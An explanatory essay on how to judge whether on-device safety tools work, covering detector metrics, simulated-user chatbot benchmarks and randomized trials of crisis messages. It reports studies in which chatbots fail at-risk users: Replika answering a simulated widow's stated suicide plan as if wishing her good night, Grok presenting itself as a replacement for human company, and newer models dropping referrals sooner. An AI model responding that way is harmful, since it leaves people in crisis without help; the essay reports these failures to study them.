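# Can you tell whether a safety intervention works without collecting user data?

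## What a safety tool is meant to do, and what stays hidden when it runs on the device

A safety intervention is a warning, message, pause or referral meant to reduce harm to the person who sees it. Phones, browsers and search engines deliver many of them, such as an alert that a text message looks like a scam, a blur over an explicit picture, or a helpline number above search results about suicide. Some interventions come from local tools, which detect risks and show messages on the user's own device and send no content elsewhere. Users have good reasons to prefer local tools, but the makers of these tools give up most of the records companies normally use to learn whether a product works, so they may never find out whether their tools prevent harm.

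Viridia's *The Guardian*, a browser extension that reached version 0.20.0 in June 2026, scans a user's conversations with the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for language that suggests distress or self-harm, growing emotional dependence on the AI, or a weakening grip on reality. It uses up to three AI models, all of which run on the user's computer. When they find something, a note appears beside the conversation. If the pattern persists or looks serious, the extension shows a pause that the user can dismiss. When the concern is self-harm, the pause includes links to crisis services such as Samaritans and the 988 line. The extension blocks nothing and makes no network requests, and its encrypted memory does not store what the user wrote. The user can mark each intervention "helpful" or "not helpful", and the mark stays on the device unless the user exports it.

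Carnegie Mellon University's *Safety Nudges*, a May 2026 extension that flags flattery and overconfidence in chatbot replies, instead sends each turn of the conversation to an external language model for review.

Viridia says that its design causes fewer false alarms. That may be true, but the listing gives no test results, and Viridia could hardly get any from ordinary use because the extension sends back almost no data. If one user dismissed every pause and ended up in hospital, and another closed the laptop and phoned a friend because of a pause, Viridia wouldn't know about either.

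### The chain from a risk to a harm avoided

An intervention helps only if several steps succeed in order, and different parties can observe different steps.

| Link | Who can observe it |
|---|---|
| A risk arises | The person. The device has only the words on the screen |
| The tool detects it | The device can log its alerts, but not the cases it missed |
| The message appears | The device |
| The person reads it | The person. The device can log how long the message stayed up |
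| The person acts | The device, if the person taps a link. Only the person, if they ring from another phone or talk to a friend |
| Harm is avoided | A hospital or death registry records the harm that did occur. Nobody observes the harm that did not |

To tell whether a safety tool works, we need to know whether it detects the right cases, whether people act on it, and whether harm falls. Showing that one of these is true does not show that the others are.

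Even a complete log of on-device alerts cannot show a detector's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, because the log omits the cases the software did not recognise. Precision, the share of alerts that are true cases, is a little easier to measure because somebody can ask the person behind each alert, though the answers are unreliable. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, studied Koko, an anonymous peer-support app whose classifiers and moderators flagged 1,580 users as possibly in crisis. About a third denied it. Roughly half of those said that Koko had misread them, and the rest said that they were writing about someone else. Yet 40.7% of the "misread" users who answered a follow-up message some hours later reported that they had used a crisis service, so some of the denials were probably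 untrue.

For outcomes further down the chain, makers usually rely on a proxy, something measurable, such as a tap on a helpline link, that stands in for the harm that matters. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* (Côté and Lane, 2024) reports on two search advertising campaigns for Quebec's suicide prevention site. Google displayed the ads for suicide-related searches 27,961 times, which led to 2,647 clicks and 55 crisis chats. It displayed the ads for searches about anxiety and depression 72,713 times, which led to 9,576 clicks but only 36 chats. The anxiety and depression campaign had a higher click rate (about 13% of displays against 9.5%) but a much lower chat rate (one for every 2,020 displays against one for every 508). If the aim was to bring people into a crisis chat, judging by clicks would have favoured the wrong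 campaign. Chats are also a proxy, because although counsellors thought that about half of their contacts had a positive impact, this doesn't establish that a suicide attempt did not happen.

### Compared with what?

Even if Viridia could observe every link, and learned that most people who encountered a pause felt better a week later, it would not know whether the pause had helped. For that it would need the treatment effect, which is the average difference between what happens to people with the intervention and what would have happened to them without it.

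A little notation makes the difficulty plain. Let Y₁ be a person's outcome with the tool, Y₀ the outcome that the same person would have had without it, and B their state at the start. The treatment effect is the average of Y₁ − Y₀, and nobody ever observes both for one person. A before-and-after study measures Y₁ − B instead, and

Y₁ − B = (Y₁ − Y₀) + (Y₀ − B).

The final bracket is the change that would have happened anyway. It can be large for people in crisis, because they tend to look for help when they feel worst, and that moment often passes.

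How large became clear in an Australian trial by van Spijker, Werner-Seidler and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking*. They recruited 418 adults with suicidal thoughts and assigned them at random to one of two six-week online courses. One was a programme built on cognitive and dialectical behaviour therapy. The other offered advice on nutrition, a healthy home, skin and teeth. In both groups suicidal thinking became less severe, by 0.56 standard deviations at the end of the course and 0.77 after a year. Between the groups there was no overall difference. Without the people reading about skin care, the therapy course would have looked like a clear success. (Both groups also had access to a crisis line and calls from it if their scores rose, so the trial does not show that everyone recovered unaided. Two thirds of the participants had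 also dropped out by the one-year mark.)

Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If chance decides who gets the tool, the two groups start out alike on average, and the outcomes of the group without it serve as an estimate of Y₀. In the Koko trial, every flagged user saw a list of crisis services, and chance decided who also got messages meant to overcome reluctance to use them. Of those with the extra messages who answered the follow-up, 48.9% said they had used a service, as did 39.8% of the comparison group, so the messages' estimated effect was about nine percentage points. Forming such groups requires no personal data, since the device can assign users at random itself, but learning what happened to each group afterwards is harder.

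Much of the research on suicide prevention lacks this comparison. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of help that people can reach without a referral or a long wait. Most of the studies of helplines and crisis chats compared people's state before and after the contact, and they consistently found improvement. The review classes only four of the 24 studies as randomized controlled trials, and all four tested web messages or educational material. Two of these found small benefits and two found none on their main measure. A trial that refused help to half of a helpline's callers would be hard to justify ethically, so the lack of such trials doesn't show that helplines are useless. But repeated before-and-after improvements are weaker evidence that they work than they seem.

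Testimony has the same gap. Ripple (also written R;pple) is a British charity whose browser tool interrupts searches about suicide and self-harm with a breathing exercise and a list of helplines. In *Suicide Prevention*, its founder, Hendy, lists 31 "lives saved", which a footnote explains are people who contacted the charity directly. Champs Public Health's *Online 'R;pple' suicide prevention tool saves lives* gives 24 on the same basis. Y₀, the outcome without the tool, is missing for every one of these people, though there is no reason to doubt their sincerity and some may well be right. The people whom the tool failed are also the least likely to contact the charity.

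### What "not collecting user data" can mean

Makers use the phrase for different arrangements. In the strictest, nothing leaves the device, which is true of The Guardian as long as nobody exports anything. Ripple is harder to classify. In *Free for individuals*, the charity says that its extension collects no personal data and cannot report activations within an organisation, but also that it has intercepted more than 120,000 searches. It could not count them unless some data left the device. Ripple's page for schools and employers, *Protect your students and staff from harmful online content*, probably explains the count. It says that when the extension triggers, the charity's servers log the user's IP address for up to a month, and its analytics record the browser type and what the user does inside the tool. The two pages may describe different versions of the software, so a user who read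 only one would have the wrong idea about the other version.

Under a looser arrangement, the company receives only noisy totals. Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp feature that Meta (2026) released in a limited beta, runs a model on the phone and warns about likely scams from people outside the user's contacts. The phone counts the warnings and whether the user then trusted the sender or blocked and reported them. It sends those counts to a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose running code outsiders can verify and whose data the operator is not meant to be able to read. Software there adds up many users' counts and applies differential privacy, which adds random noise to guarantee that the published result barely depends on any one person's data. Meta receives the result and treats the action counts as a measure of false alarms. This is reasonable but not fully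 reliable, because a user who already believes the scammer will also press "trust".

Tools can also use opt-in export, where data stay on the device until the user chooses to send them. A WhatsApp user who marks a chat as trusted can choose to share the last five messages received, and the Guardian's feedback file is likewise sent only if the user chooses. Users who send data may differ from those who don't.

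Koko went further and kept anonymous records. It asked for no name, age or location, but it stored posts, a random identifier for each user and the answers to its follow-up questions, which is why researchers could run a trial on it. (A post about one's own life can of course identify its writer without a name.)

Finally, some services keep identified records. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports a trial in four US health systems that randomized 18,882 outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts. Because the health systems knew who their patients were, the researchers could check medical records for later self-harm and state mortality data for suicides. None of the other arrangements lets anyone follow a particular person from seeing a message to a later hospital visit.

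### The case for testing, and the case for leaving people alone

That trial is also the best reason to want evidence. One of the programmes it tested was a brief online course in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, such as mindfulness and paced breathing, which the health systems offered in addition to usual care. Few people would think to object to such a course. Over 18 months, 206 of the 6,227 patients with access to it harmed themselves or died by suicide, compared with 162 of the 6,187 in usual care. The rate of self-harm was 29% higher, with a 97.5% confidence interval from 2% to 64%. The size of the harm is uncertain, because the lower end of that interval is close to zero and the interval for severe self-harm alone includes no effect. But the raw difference is about seven extra cases per thousand people, which no user or clinician could have noticed unaided. The maker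 of a local tool with the same effect would have no way to notice it either.

Milder harms are easier to imagine. In one survey that Spahn and colleagues include, 12% of users of a moderated suicide-prevention forum felt worse after visiting it, and 35% felt better. A detector that raises false alarms may upset people who were fine, or lead them to dismiss a later pause that would have helped them.

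Ripple gives organisations false reassurance when it tells them that if its extension has never triggered, "your people have not been in crisis on a managed device during that period". The extension could have missed someone. For illustration, a detector with the 64% sensitivity that Koko's classifier achieved on a large labelled sample would have a 36% chance of missing one employee in crisis. With three such employees, the chance of missing all of them would be nearly 5% (0.36³), if the misses were independent. An employee may also search in words that the tool does not recognise. In any case, the employer receives no report of activations, so it cannot distinguish a tool that never triggered from one that triggered fifty times.

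Collecting the evidence can hurt people too. A conversation in which someone tells a chatbot about wanting to die is among the most sensitive text a company could hold, and the technical protections have limits. Meta concedes that its sealed hardware's guarantees "are not absolute". Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, describe a Google system that adds a layer of encryption for this reason. They expect researchers to keep finding side channels, which are leaks through by-products of a computation, such as its timing.

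Monitoring may also drive people away. When suicide.ca sorted requests for its crisis chat, its last question asked for a first name or an alias. Of the 5,825 people who reached that question, only 2,711 answered it, while very few left at the questions about suicidal thoughts. Some may have tired by then, but more than half left even though an alias would have revealed almost nothing about them. Among Koko users who doubted that they would use a crisis service, 42.5% said one reason was that they did not want the police called. Fear of a police visit is different from fear of a usage counter, so finding out whether monitoring itself drives people away would take separate evidence. Without that evidence, it would be risky to assume that monitoring has no such effect in a tool that reads private conversations.

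Holding the data also doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from it. Google shows crisis helpline numbers above the results of suicide-related searches on its own search engine. In 2024, Côté and Lane knew of no published data on whether showing the numbers leads more people to call.

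## Tests with written cases and simulated users

The maker of a local tool can test it before anyone installs it. In the simplest test, the maker runs the detector on messages that people have already sorted into true cases and everything else, and counts how often its results match their sorting. In a more elaborate test, a language model plays a person at risk and talks to a chatbot, and clinicians or a second model grade the chatbot's replies. Neither test needs real users, so neither intrudes on their privacy, but a good score is hard to interpret.

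### From a laboratory score to a false alarm

The peer-support app Koko was given the simpler kind of test. Trained coders agreed on labels for about 10,000 posts, calling a post a crisis if the writer might be at risk of serious, imminent physical harm. Jaroszewski and colleagues report that the app's classifiers had a sensitivity of 64%, a precision of 90% and a specificity (the share of non-cases correctly left alone) of 98%.

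Sensitivity and specificity describe how the detector treats each kind of post. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all posts that are true cases. If p stands for the base rate, then

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

The top line counts correct alerts and the bottom line counts all alerts. Here is Koko's detector applied to 100,000 posts at three base rates.

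| True crises | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (5%) | 3,200 | 1,800 | 1,900 | 63% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 640 | 360 | 1,980 | 24% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 64 | 36 | 1,998 | 3% |

The detector is the same in every row. It is useful in the first row, but in the last, about 97 of every 100 posts it flags are harmless. The number of false alarms barely changes, because nearly all posts are harmless in every row and the detector flags 2% of the harmless ones.

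Koko's published figures, including the 90%, fit together if about a sixth of the test posts were crises, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. The researchers still applied the 90% to ordinary use, and expected about 9.5% of the users they flagged to be false alarms. In the trial, 18% of flagged users said that Koko had misread them. The comparison is rough, because some of those denials were doubtful and human moderators had also reviewed the less certain posts. Still, the formula predicts a larger share of flags to be false alarms when crises are rarer.

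A screening method can also have high sensitivity and specificity but low precision on real cases. *Suicide Risk Screening* describes a method that researchers tried on 5,934 students at one university. Counsellors placed 42 of them in the suicide-risk category. The method's sensitivity was 83.3% and its specificity 91.6%, but its precision was 6.6%, which means it wrongly flagged about fourteen students for every one it flagged correctly.

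Some services can tolerate that because an alert goes to a person first. When Koko's classifiers were less than 95% confident, three trained moderators looked at the post, taking 77 seconds on average. A local tool has no moderators, so it must either show its doubtful alerts to the user or withhold them. It may also check many messages. At 98% specificity per message, a user who writes fifty ordinary messages a day would set off one false alarm a day on average. The Guardian shows a pause only after a persistent pattern or a serious sign, which should help, though less so if the errors repeat, as they might for a user who is writing a novel about a depressed character.

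### When a model plays the person at risk

Sorted messages can test a detector, but they can't show how a chatbot responds or how it behaves fifteen turns into a conversation. Researchers have used simulated users to study this. The studies below tested chatbots rather than local tools, but a maker could run the same conversations through a detector on its own computer.

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an open-source benchmark from the mental-health company Spring Health. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked the benchmark using 90 simulated conversations. Clinicians wrote ten user profiles, ranging from no suicide risk to immediate risk and from guarded to open. Three language models each played all ten profiles in conversations with each of three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), for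 up to 20 turns. Three clinicians from a pool of six then rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user towards human help, stayed supportive and was honest about the limits of an AI.

The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model judge with the same scoring guide agreed with their majority view at 0.81. That is high enough to make automated grading useful, but the judge was weaker at catching the most harmful replies. The clinicians' majority found a high potential for harm in 106 ratings, and the four models that took turns as judge caught between 82 and 90 of them. A developer who relied on the judge alone would miss roughly a fifth of the worst replies. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and a high potential for harm.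 All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, as did the researchers, so outside clinicians might agree less.

The ratings also show why recognising a risk and responding well to it need separate scores. Clinicians found in only 4 of 270 ratings that the chatbot had failed to recognise a risk, but in 144 they found that it had failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently safe.

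Test results depend heavily on where the test stops. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Each conversation began with one of 15 disclosures adapted from a clinical scale, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined ("No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you"), up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

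Referrals appeared in 99.7% of first replies, so a test that stopped there would have passed every chatbot. The chatbots differed widely in later replies. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

Gemini was the most persistent, but it isn't clear that persistence is good. Once the subject had changed, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal but rarely mentioned outside help. Either habit might put a real person off or keep them talking, and Nepal and colleagues leave open how a chatbot should respond. They note that only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user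 from seeking it. Koko's randomized trial tested extra messages centered on that question with real people.

Nepal and colleagues tested the models through programming interfaces, without the instructions and filters that companies add to their apps. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public apps. A language model played six characters, from a 13-year-old girl to an elderly widow. It played each character at two stages, first with suicidal thoughts but no plan, and then explicitly planning suicide. The team kept 960 conversations of 20 turns each, and another model, GPT-5.4, graded every turn.

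At the ideation stage, the companion apps (three Character.AI characters and Replika) gave a crisis referral in 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5). At the planning stage, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%. Each percentage is based on 240 conversations.

The reliability of these results depends on how accurately GPT-5.4 graded the conversations. Six experts approved the definitions in the scoring guide but did not grade the conversations themselves, so the study gives no error rate for GPT-5.4. If it is about as fallible as VERA-MH's judge, grading errors are very unlikely to explain the difference between 83% and 5%. The main gap is therefore probably real, but small differences between products are less certain.

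Liao and colleagues also scored whether models recognised the risk separately from how they behaved. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, so it would have done well on a test of detection alone. Yet 82.5% of its conversations contained five or more instances of behaviour classed as harmful in the scoring guide, such as presenting itself as a replacement for human company.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

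A language model playing a suicidal user may write the way suicidal people sound in fiction, so some studies use humans instead. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversation with an open model, OLMo-2-32b. Each message introduced one risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, which the participants put into their own words. They coded 829 of the model's replies. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the person to go on talking, which is contrary to good clinical practice. However, the participants were only imagining a client, and the researchers acknowledge that their results cannot directly address effects on individuals.

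Researchers have mostly checked simulated users by asking clinicians whether the conversations seem real. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians gave the simulated users a median of 4 out of 5 for how they presented themselves and 3 out of 5 for how they communicated. More seriously, the users' openness about their suicidal thoughts matched the assigned profile in only 36.5% of ratings. Guarded people are the hardest for a detector to catch, so a test that cannot reliably simulate them may be easier than it looks.

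In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), nine people who knew about treating substance use disorders rated simulated patients above the midpoint for realism. But one thought a patient talked "like a dramatic Disney movie", and another saw the patient and therapist, both of them language models, get stuck in a loop. *SimAI* (2026) builds each patient around a network of thoughts, feelings and behaviours. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed these patients and, on average, rated them more authentic than patients from competing simulators.

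Such ratings are of doubtful value. *VERA-MH* (2026) itself points out that there is no gold standard for realism. Clinicians mostly know how people talk in therapy, and people are usually more direct with a chatbot. A simulated patient could also seem convincing because it matches a stereotype.

*The Average Patient* (2026) compares questionnaire answers instead of relying on impressions. The researchers told 17 language models that they had depression of a given severity and had them fill in the PHQ-9, a standard form with nine questions about symptoms. They then compared each model with real respondents who had the same total score. At the higher totals, real people answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, because even someone badly depressed may sleep well or eat normally. The models did so for 0–4.5%. Across eight questionnaires, real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times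 as much as those of models with the same total. When told that their depression was mild, the models exaggerated it, producing a median score of 12, above the mild range's upper limit of 9.

Humans pretending to be injured did better than the models. The study also used data on students whom other researchers had asked to fake the after-effects of an injury for money. These students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals. For models playing an injured student, this ratio was never above 0.37.

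This is worse than a general lack of realism because it probably makes a detector look better than it is. If every simulated depressed person has nearly every symptom, a detector has many chances to pick something up, and its sensitivity will look high. The simulations also include few people who sleep badly and feel worthless but have no thoughts of suicide, the sort of people who set off false alarms. When the researchers gave a model a real person's symptom profile to put into words, they recovered between half and two thirds of the missing variation. Such profiles can come from public health surveys, so a tool's maker wouldn't need its own users' data.

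Real conversations would be a better check, and two companies have used some. Gupta, Surolia and colleagues tested one safety layer of Wysa, a therapy chatbot made by their employer, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (July 2026). Their test set combined redacted real conversations with synthetic ones derived from real ones, and Wysa's therapists labelled the messages. Six language models sorted the messages into seven categories, with and without first seeing similar messages the therapists had labelled.

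The help made a large difference to weak models. GPT-4.1 nano's sensitivity to panic attacks rose from 16% to 74%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 56% to 86%, but its precision on the same category fell from 91% to 64%, a common tradeoff when a model catches more cases. The study provides limited evidence about simulated users because it reports accuracy for real and synthetic messages together, so readers cannot tell whether the synthetic ones were easier. The team also discarded messages whose intent they could not identify, although ambiguous messages are part of what makes real use hard. None of the seven categories was self-harm.

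*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) first tested Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support, and six general models on four published sets of test prompts. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Every model scored close to 100% on two of the sets, so those sets were no longer useful for telling better models from worse ones. The study then examined 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share them for research.

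Ash runs a classifier, separate from the chatbot, that checks the user's messages for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. This is the part of Ash most like a local tool's detector. A model judge read every conversation, and clinicians reviewed those that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not. They confirmed 80 true cases among them, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of these. The classifier and the judge had both flagged another 456 conversations, which the clinicians did not review. The classifier missed about 15% of the true cases if all 456 were real, and a larger share if many were false alarms.

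One of the misses involved a user who had explained a private code to Ash, in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, although the chatbot interpreted them correctly. Someone writing a test set would be unlikely to include such a case.

To check the judge, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how it had classified them. Six (1%) contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge caught all six and wrongly flagged five of the other 594, so its specificity was 99.2% but its precision was only 6 in 11. Its sensitivity is uncertain because there were only six cases to catch. The 95% confidence interval extends down to 54%, since a judge that caught only 54% of cases would get six in a row about one time in forty.

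Simulated users have faults, but they make it practical to test a detector on rare cases. Suppose a detector's true sensitivity is 80% and its maker wants to measure it to within ten percentage points. That takes about 60 true cases, and at a base rate of 1%, clinicians would have to read some 6,000 private conversations to find them. A simulator can produce 60 cases on demand, and can do so again for every new version of the detector. The maker of a local tool has no conversations to read, though there are ways to measure accuracy on users' own devices.

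Failures in these tests are easier to interpret than passes. When Liao and colleagues' simulated widow announced that she was about to act on her plan, Replika replied as if wishing her good night. That failure matters even if the widow was not lifelike, because a real user who typed the same words could get the same answer. A pass shows that the tool can respond correctly to the words in the test. It is weaker evidence about other words and about users who hint, joke or refuse to explain themselves, and the results from Ash and *The Average Patient* suggest that makers should expect their tools to do somewhat worse in real use. Even with a perfect simulator, the methods described here could not show whether a tool helps anyone, because they grade only the tool's replies and involve no real person whose outcome the tool could change.

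## Randomized trials of crisis messages

Koko ran a randomized trial of crisis messages in 2017, and 113, the Netherlands' national suicide prevention helpline, ran one in 2022. Neither service learned anyone's name. Both trials tested the idea that people avoid helplines partly because of worries that a few sentences could ease. Koko's results suggest that such sentences work, but 113's were mostly disappointing.

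### Koko's answers to common worries

Jaroszewski and colleagues asked thousands of Koko's users why they had avoided the crisis services the app listed, then categorized a random sample of 245 replies. About 13% came from people who thought they weren't in danger and could manage alone. The researchers chose not to challenge this belief, because some of those people might be right and the others might feel dismissed. They wrote short answers to five other common worries.

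Koko assigned users to groups as soon as they opened an account. Its server generated a random string of letters and digits for each account, converted the characters to numbers and added them up. It put accounts with odd totals in the treatment group and accounts with even totals in the comparison group. Koko had built this method for A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, such as different colour schemes, by showing them to random groups of users.

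Over six weeks, 39,450 people joined, and 29,304 of them wrote a post. Koko flagged 1,580 as possibly in crisis, 775 in the treatment group and 805 in the comparison group. Its classifiers had missed about a third of crisis posts in testing, so the trial provides little evidence about people who hide their distress well. The comparison group saw the list of services and then continued using the app.

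Koko asked the treatment group how likely they were to try the services. Only about a fifth said "very likely", and Koko let them skip the next step so as not to delay them. The rest saw a menu of the five worries and could tap on any that applied. The most common was "I just want to chat" (53.1%), and 30.7% felt that their thoughts were too intense. A user who feared a visit from the police could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

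Five hours later, Koko sent everyone a notification asking whether they had tried any of the services. Only 652 people (41.3%) answered, typically about eleven hours after they had seen the list. The nine-point difference in reported use (48.9% against 39.8%) is based only on their answers. If none of the others had used a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, and Koko would have had to send its extra messages to 23 people, rather than 11, for each additional person who used one. The real number could lie outside that range, because nobody knows how many of the people who didn't answer used a service.

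It's also unclear from the trial which part of the package worked. The comparison group wasn't asked how likely they were to use the services, and answering that question may itself prompt people to act. The facts about helplines may have added little, since users who explored more of the worries were no more likely to report using a service, and it made no difference which worry they explored. However, the numbers were too small to settle this.

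The largest identifiable gain was for Crisis Text Line, which 18.5% of the treatment group and 14.4% of the comparison group said they had used. Use of suicide hotlines barely differed (5.2% and 4.6%). Differences this small could easily be chance, though the pattern would make sense for people who just want to chat.

### The same idea at a Dutch helpline

Around 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test of suicidal thoughts on 113's website. About 70% of them score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues used Koko's idea to try to raise that share in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (2024).

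For two months in late 2022, 113 asked people who came for the test whether they would join a study. Those who agreed read an information page and consented, and the others took the ordinary test. The trial excluded people who were under 16, scored below the threshold or already said they were likely to contact the helpline. That left 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts and little wish to talk to a counsellor.

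Everybody in the trial first picked a reason for not wanting to talk. The most common was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough." For 610 people, chosen at random, the next page addressed their reason with friendly advice, a quotation from someone who had sought help and two quotations from counsellors. The other 612 read the site's general advice. At the end, everyone could click either "exit" or "helpline".

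Among the 772 people who completed the trial, 33.1% of those who had read the tailored page chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others. Chance could easily produce this difference. The results were similar for men and for people aged 40 to 70, whom 113 particularly wanted to reach.

On a five-point scale, participants' stated likelihood of contacting the helpline rose from 2.41 to 2.78 in the tailored group and from 2.40 to 2.55 in the other group. Van der Burgt and colleagues find this encouraging, but they couldn't check whether anyone acted on it. To keep the trial anonymous, 113 had recorded no identifying information or IP addresses, so it couldn't follow up with participants.

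More than a third of the participants closed the page before the end. By the published counts, 40% left in the tailored group and 34% in the other, perhaps because the tailored page had more to read. If the most reluctant people left first, those who stayed in the tailored group would have been slightly keener than average. That should have raised their use of the link, but it was no higher than in the other group. The researchers also used statistics to estimate the missing answers and reached the same conclusion about the link.

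### Why the two results differ

| | Koko | 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Everyone whom the app flagged | Visitors who took the test, scored high, were reluctant to call and agreed to join |
| What the comparison group saw | A list of crisis services | A question about their reasons, then general advice |
| Help on offer | Several crisis services, by phone or text | 113's own phone line and chat |
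| Main outcome | Users' own reports some hours later | Use of a link on the last page |
| With the extra message | 48.9% | 33.1% |
| Without it | 39.8% | 35.7% |

Chance may account for some of the gap. Calculated from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 2 to 17 percentage points for Koko and from −9 to 4 for 113, where positive values are in the intended direction. A true effect of three points would fit both. But two trials of equally effective messages would differ by at least this much only about 2% of the time, so something besides chance probably contributed.

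One possible reason the results differ is that the trials measured different outcomes. The link on 113's page recorded only what people did in the first few minutes, so someone who pressed "exit" and phoned that evening counted as a failure. Koko asked hours later about contact with a service by any route, so its trial could detect effects that take time.

Self-reports can overstate the message's effect. People whom an app has just gently urged to use a crisis service may not like to admit that they didn't, and Koko had urged the treatment group harder. Even a few people saying yes out of politeness would inflate the difference between the groups. Clicks avoid this problem, but they don't show that a conversation took place, as the search advertising campaigns for Quebec's suicide prevention site demonstrated.

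Intentions are weaker evidence than either. In the Dutch trial, 113 asked about intentions minutes after people had read a page written to persuade them. Koko's data show roughly how well intentions predict reported use. Of the users who said "very likely", 69.0% later reported using a service, compared with 43.3% of the others. If we generously assume that the Dutch scale worked like Koko's question and that raising someone's intention changed their behaviour accordingly, the extra rise of about 0.2 points would mean roughly two more callers for every hundred people.

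The comparison groups may matter as much as the outcomes. In 113's trial, both groups had to think about why they were reluctant and only the response to their reason differed, whereas in Koko's trial only the treatment group had to think about it. If the question helps people but the answer does not, Koko's trial would find an effect and 113's would not. Neither trial can confirm this, but a third could by asking everyone the question and giving only half of them the answers.

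The participants also differed. 113's were already on a suicide prevention website, so they knew about the helpline and had decided against it. Many of Koko's users had come for peer support from strangers, probably without a crisis line in mind, and had more room to change their behaviour. Koko's users are the better guide for a tool like The Guardian, which interrupts people who are doing something else. A maker who copied Koko's messages could reasonably hope for a small benefit, but shouldn't count on nine percentage points.

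### Experiments without consent

Koko's users had accepted terms that let the company share their posts for research, and Harvard's ethics board approved the analysis of the anonymous records. Jaroszewski and colleagues still thought the ethics were unsettled. They asked how much users should know about experiments on a health app, and whether such experiments should have to promise more benefit than those on, say, a finance app, since health app users are more likely to be vulnerable.

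A later trial led to a public dispute over those questions. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, tested a longer message on social media users aged 18 to 25. Koko's software looked for more than a thousand words and phrases linked to distress or self-harm on platforms such as Tumblr and Discord. It directed people who used them to Koko's scripted chatbot, which showed them a privacy policy and terms of service. Users then received, at random, either a crisis hotline number or a one-minute exercise. The exercise included pictures of cats and asked what had upset them, what helped them cope and whom they could talk to. It ended with a safety plan to save as a screenshot and details of how to reach a hotline.

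The trial had 374 participants. Those who did the exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness ten minutes later than the comparison group, and were more than twice as likely to say they had used the resources Koko gave them. The second result is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison group's resource was a phone number, while the exercise group also had a plan they had already written, which they could truthfully say they had used without contacting anyone. The exercise also asked people to promise to check their notifications the next day. If the comparison group got no such request, the two groups may have answered the follow-up at different rates.

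Participants had agreed to Koko's terms, but nobody had separately asked for their consent to the study. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called the trial "completely, horribly unethical" and objected to trying unproven interventions on people who might be suicidal. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute said that the trial had no protections for people it made worse, and that participants' demographic answers could help identify them.

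Robert Morris, who co-founded Koko and worked on both of its trials, replied that a consent form at that moment would drive many people away from help. Jessica Schleider, a Stony Brook University psychologist and another of the researchers, said that Koko had planned and run the evaluation itself. She said her laboratory had only analysed data without names, so the university's ethics board had ruled that the laboratory's part was not research on human subjects.

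Morris is right that asking for consent shrinks a trial. Judging by 113's usual traffic, about 28% of the people who took its test during the Dutch trial did so as part of the study. But those who declined lost nothing, because 113 sent them to the ordinary test. Koko could likewise have given the hotline number to anyone who refused. Its trial would have been smaller, and the results would have applied only to people willing to join a trial.

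Caplan's objection is rather broad, since it would also apply to showing an untested message to everybody, which platforms routinely do without measuring the effects. The comparison group in this trial got what social media platforms usually offer. The risk fell on the people who got the exercise, and the online skills course that appeared to increase self-harm in four US health systems shows that this risk is real. That is a good reason to follow people for longer than ten minutes, as Perakslis wanted.

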